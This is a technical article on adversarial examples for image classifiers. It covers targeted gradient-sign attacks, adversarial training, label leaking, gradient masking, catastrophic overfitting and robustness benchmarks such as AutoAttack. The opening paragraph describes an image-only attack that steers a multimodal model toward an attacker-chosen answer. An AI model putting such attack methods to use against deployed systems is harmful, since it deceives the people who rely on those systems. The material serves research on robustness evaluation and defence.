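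A choice among six labels is an easier test for the attacker than an open question, since the target label only has to outscore the true label and four random alternatives. To attack open questions, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* extends the target loss to whole answers. The attacker specifies an answer, and the loss measures how improbable each successive word or word fragment is under the substitute model, given the image, the question and the preceding part of that answer. The attack changes only the image.

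## Targeted steps in adversarial training and robustness tests

Defenders also use gradient-sign attacks, both to train networks on attacked images and to measure how much accuracy trained networks keep under attack. Targeted steps are useful for both, even when the defender doesn't care which wrong label the network outputs.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training replaces some or all of the training images with attacked versions that keep their correct labels, made afresh at every step. Mądry and colleagues frame the task as choosing weights that make the worst case as mild as possible:

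minimise over the weights: average over (x, y) of [ the largest J(x', y) with |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it. A one-step attack needs one gradient per image in addition to the one for the weights, so training takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. With a 20-step attack, it takes about 21 times as much.

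Kurakin and colleagues used a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training on ImageNet, but it still took 50 machines. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions and gave each attacked image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. They drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for every attacked image because networks trained at a single ε resisted only attacks at that ε.

They also compared several one-step attacks as training material. The table shows top-1 accuracy partway through training, with FGSM as the test attack.

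| Attack used in training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Step that makes the prediction less certain | 76.4% | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Targeted step, random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Targeted step, least-likely class ("step l.l.") | 76.3% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| Random noise | 76.6% | 38.3% | 31.8% |

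Training with FGSM gives the highest accuracy on attacked images, but that accuracy is higher than on clean images, and a working attack should not raise accuracy. Excluding FGSM, the two targeted steps give much higher accuracy than the rest, which is why Kurakin and colleagues recommended them. Training on "step l.l." alone also made the network robust to all the other one-step attacks they tried.

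*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion and trains on FGSM. In its experiments, FGSM did more damage than either targeted step, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained with any of the three attacks. Least-likely targets were also weak in a single step in Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 results. This is a fair objection, since a stronger attack should approximate the inner maximum better, but it doesn't address the suspicious FGSM row.

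### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues attributed the results in that row to an effect they call label leaking. They fully trained two networks and tested each with the attack used in its training.

| Training and test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| "Step l.l." | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

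At ε = 16, FGSM raised accuracy by 10.4 points, so the attack corrected at least 5,200 of the network's mistakes on 50,000 photographs.

FGSM can reveal the correct label to the network because its formula contains that label. Suppose a network mistakes a photograph of a dog for a wolf. FGSM still uses the label "dog", so it changes the pixels to make "dog" less probable. If the correct label were "wolf", the same photograph would receive a different pattern of changes. FGSM produces these patterns in a single step by a simple, fixed rule, so a network that sees thousands of them in training can learn to recognize a pattern directed against "dog" and answer "dog". The clean photograph contains no such hint, and neither does the "step l.l." version, whose pattern does not depend on the correct label.

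Strictly defined, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. Kurakin and colleagues tested the handwritten-digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. The leaks had gone unnoticed because the attack caused many more errors than that, which kept accuracy below the clean level.

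Label leaking disappears with iterative attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied and harder to recognise. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also lists the absence of label leaking as an advantage of training with PGD.

A one-step attack on the loss difference probably leaks labels as well, though none of these experiments tried it. Its direction, the gradient of z_t − z_y, depends on the true class, and Kurakin and colleagues saw leaking, to a lesser degree, with other one-step attacks that use the true label. The step differs from the ordinary targeted one mainly on images that the network is unsure about or misclassifies, where a hint about the true class could raise accuracy.

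For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the network's own most likely label. For the loss difference, this means finding the highest-scoring class ŷ on the clean image and following the gradient of z_t − z_ŷ. The perturbation then can't reveal the true label, as long as the target is also chosen without using it.

Predicted labels have a poor record in adversarial training. The network trained on FGSM with predicted labels kept only 40.0% accuracy at ε = 16, barely more than the 36.7% of the baseline without adversarial training. This is odd, because FGSM with predicted labels is identical to FGSM with true labels whenever the prediction is correct, and Kurakin and colleagues don't explain the result. For one-step training, the plain target loss is better supported by evidence and doesn't need the true label.

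### The same network under iterative attacks

Avoiding label leaking did not make the network robust. These are the top-1 accuracies of Inception v3 after training on "step l.l.", beside those of the standard network at the largest budget.

| Test attack | Standard, ε = 16 | Trained, ε = 2 | Trained, ε = 4 | Trained, ε = 8 | Trained, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Step l.l." | 29.5% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
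| Iterative least-likely | 0.7% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | 25.9% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network kept 73.9% accuracy against the attack used in its training, but 1.5% against the iterative version of that attack. Under the basic iterative attack, it was slightly less accurate than the standard network.

Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative examples but saw no benefit, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Doubling the number of filters in each layer brought accuracy under one-step attacks close to clean accuracy, but did not do the same for iterative attacks. They were somewhat reassured that iterative attacks transfer poorly, which would protect a network whose weights are secret.

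### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined the same trained network and found that its resistance to one-step attacks was partly an illusion. A network can get a low loss on one-step training examples either by becoming robust or by developing gradients at the training images that are so misleading that the attack produces only weak perturbations. The misleading region can be tiny. Even if the loss slopes the wrong way only within one pixel level of the clean image, a one-step attack follows that slope for its entire perturbation budget.

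To get out of that region, Tramèr and colleagues first moved every value up or down at random by half the budget, then computed the gradient and used the other half for a "step l.l." move. This attack still needs only one gradient computation. They compared it with the plain step and with a two-step attack at a budget of about 16. The figures are error rates, so higher figures mean a stronger attack.

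| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Trained on "step l.l." |
|---|---|---|
| "Step l.l." | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random half-step, then "step l.l." | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two least-likely steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

A second gradient strengthens the attack more than a random step does on the standard network, but less on the adversarially trained one. On the trained network, then, the gradient at the clean image was a less effective attack direction than a random one.

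The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the standard network's (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss around the images had not become flat. But the loss produced by "step l.l." fell from 19% to 7% of the loss reached by an iterative attack. (The paper says the step gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but its argument only makes sense if 19% is the ratio.) This is gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer gives the attack a useful direction but the network remains vulnerable.

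Gradient masking does not protect against an attacker who computes the gradient on another network. One-step adversarial images made on Inception v4, an undefended network, caused a 36.3% error rate on the adversarially trained network, compared with 26.6% for images made on the trained network itself. The highest error rate from a transferred attack was 40.8%. Keeping the weights secret therefore protected the network less than Kurakin and colleagues had expected.

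Ensemble adversarial training takes some of the attacked images from other networks with fixed weights, so the network in training can't weaken those images by distorting its own gradient. The method lowered the worst error rate on transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4% for Inception v3, and from 34.5% to 27.0% for the larger Inception ResNet v2. The larger network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of the 2017 competition's defence track. Neither network resisted iterative attacks by someone who had its weights.

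### Catastrophic overfitting and random starts

Multi-step PGD training avoids most of this trouble but takes more computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter argued in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that one-step training could do nearly as well if each attack began at a random point within the budget. They trained with untargeted FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, and tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

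| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start, step 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start, step 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start, step 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Wong and colleagues call their method as effective as PGD training. It matches the 45.80% reported for the original PGD-trained network, but PGD with the same speed-ups scores more than four percentage points higher in their table.

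In catastrophic overfitting, a model becomes robust during adversarial training and then loses that robustness within a single pass over the data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around the 23rd pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have mistaken the collapse for a large gain in robustness.

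They also found that a random start postpones the failure without curing it. With the step size Wong and colleagues recommend, one-step training worked up to a budget of 9 and gave 0% at a budget of 10. Nor does the randomness itself seem to matter. A random start shortens the average perturbation, and a shorter step stays closer to where the linear approximation holds. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8 to 7 and no randomness reached 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start. (Both runs stopped early, before any collapse.)

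Their own remedy, GradAlign, penalises the network during training if its gradient at a clean image points in a different direction from its gradient at a random nearby point. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists other fixes, including stronger noise without clipping and starting points that are learned or carried over from earlier passes, but says that none of them adequately explains the failure.

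These experiments used the untargeted step, so they don't show whether training with a targeted step collapses at the same budgets. Tramèr and colleagues found masking in a network trained on "step l.l.", which suggests that using a targeted step doesn't prevent such failures.

One-step training still saves computation. In Yu and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the fast-trained network of Wong and colleagues kept 43.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the standard test, and the best network kept 65.87%. The best network is also far larger, so the gap isn't all due to the training attack. In Croce and Hein's 2020 survey, the most robust defences were variations on multi-step adversarial training or fine-tuned versions of it.

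### Testing by aiming at every wrong class

A robustness test measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. The measured figure can only be too high, because a stronger attack might find errors that this one missed. So the tester wants the attack that finds the most errors of any kind.

The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues is a good way to find adversarial examples. It applies the loss difference to each wrong class in turn, including classes that an untargeted attack may miss on every restart, and counts any misclassification as a success.

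The method's guarantee for linear classifiers doesn't carry over to deep networks, but adversarially trained networks often behave almost linearly near their test images, so Gowal and colleagues expected the method to do well on them. They gave it and ordinary PGD the same number of gradient computations and tuned only PGD separately for each network, which if anything favours PGD.

| Network | PGD | MultiTargeted |
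|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The CIFAR-10 gaps are small, at 46 and 63 images out of 10,000, but PGD had already used 180 restarts of 1,000 steps on each image, and further restarts were adding almost nothing. On the digits, PGD did slightly better. The digit network is much less linear around its images, so Gowal and colleagues think extra restarts matter more there than the choice of objective.

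On ImageNet, a network with "denoising" layers looked more robust than a standard network of similar design under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Both networks had been trained against random targets. Testing with one random target per image would have been even more misleading than ordinary PGD, since the ImageNet networks in Wang and Zhang's comparison kept far more accuracy under random targets than under an untargeted attack.

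### What it costs, and how AutoAttack limits it

With ten classes there are nine targets, so running a 100-step attack toward each one takes 900 gradient computations per image. With 1,000 classes it takes 99,900 per image, or about 100 million for a test on 1,000 photographs. The tester can stop working on an image after the first successful attack, but robust images need all of the computations.

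Gowal and colleagues suggest aiming only at the wrong classes with the highest scores. On ImageNet, two targets per image were already enough to beat PGD at equal cost. Croce and Hein settled on nine for AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks:

| Attack | What it does | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, untargeted | Raises the true-class loss | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | Raises the targeted logits ratio (DLR) | 9 targets, 100 steps each |
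| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the true and target classes | 9 targets, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Changes random squares, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Its nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits but only nine of 999 on ImageNet, so it can miss errors that a lower-ranked target would expose. FAB is targeted because the untargeted version uses the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between two classes.

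Croce and Hein compared the targeted DLR attack with an untargeted DLR attack that had five restarts. Outside handwritten digits, the targeted attack lowered accuracy more in 35 of 36 cases. The median difference was 2.75 points on the 24 CIFAR-10 networks they tested at a budget of 8, and the largest was 12.48. On an ImageNet network, accuracy was 27.7% under the targeted attack, compared with 32.0% under the untargeted one. On digits, the targeted attack was weaker for six of nine networks, but Square Attack was stronger than both there. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the targeted attack takes 900 steps for its nine targets, while the untargeted attack takes 500 for its five restarts. Gowal and colleagues gained little from extra restarts, so the additional steps probably explain only a small part of the difference.

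One defence shows how much the choice of test can matter. Wang and Zhang trained their CIFAR-10 networks on one-step targeted attacks, aimed at the most probable wrong class from a random start, and reported 66.9% accuracy under attack for one of them. Croce and Hein got these results for it:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on the true-class loss, untargeted | 69.62% |
| Auto-PGD on DLR, untargeted | 36.58% |
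| Auto-PGD on DLR, nine targets | 29.73% |
| All of AutoAttack | 26.93% |

Most of the drop came from replacing the true-class loss, and targeting each class added another seven points. Across the 49 networks in the main test, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while the untargeted attack on the true-class loss was 89 points behind on one network.

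### Current benchmarks

Yu and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the de facto standard, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, reports AutoAttack results. Researchers were still using AutoAttack's four attacks in 2026. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, for example, runs them at several budgets on 1,024 validation images per network.

Stronger tests combine several attacks or objectives. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, let a program choose which attacks to combine and how many steps to give each. The resulting ensembles gave a lower robust accuracy than the best previously known figure for 29 of 45 leading RobustBench defences. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches objectives within a single run because no objective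 proved reliable alone. Combining the true-class loss with a margin or with DLR lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 points on average, respectively.

Targeting may also matter less when the untargeted objective is better. With their rescaled true-class loss and only 100 untargeted steps, Yu and colleagues came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks. The remaining network, trained with a method called MMA, kept 47.05% accuracy under their attack but 39.76% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had also found that targeting helped unusually much on an MMA network, by 8.5 points. An untargeted attack that takes little compute can therefore serve for routine checks during development, but it can greatly overestimate the robustness of an occasional network.

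Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one design, so the evaluation checklist that the 2026 paper follows also includes adaptive attacks, which the tester builds for the defence being tested.
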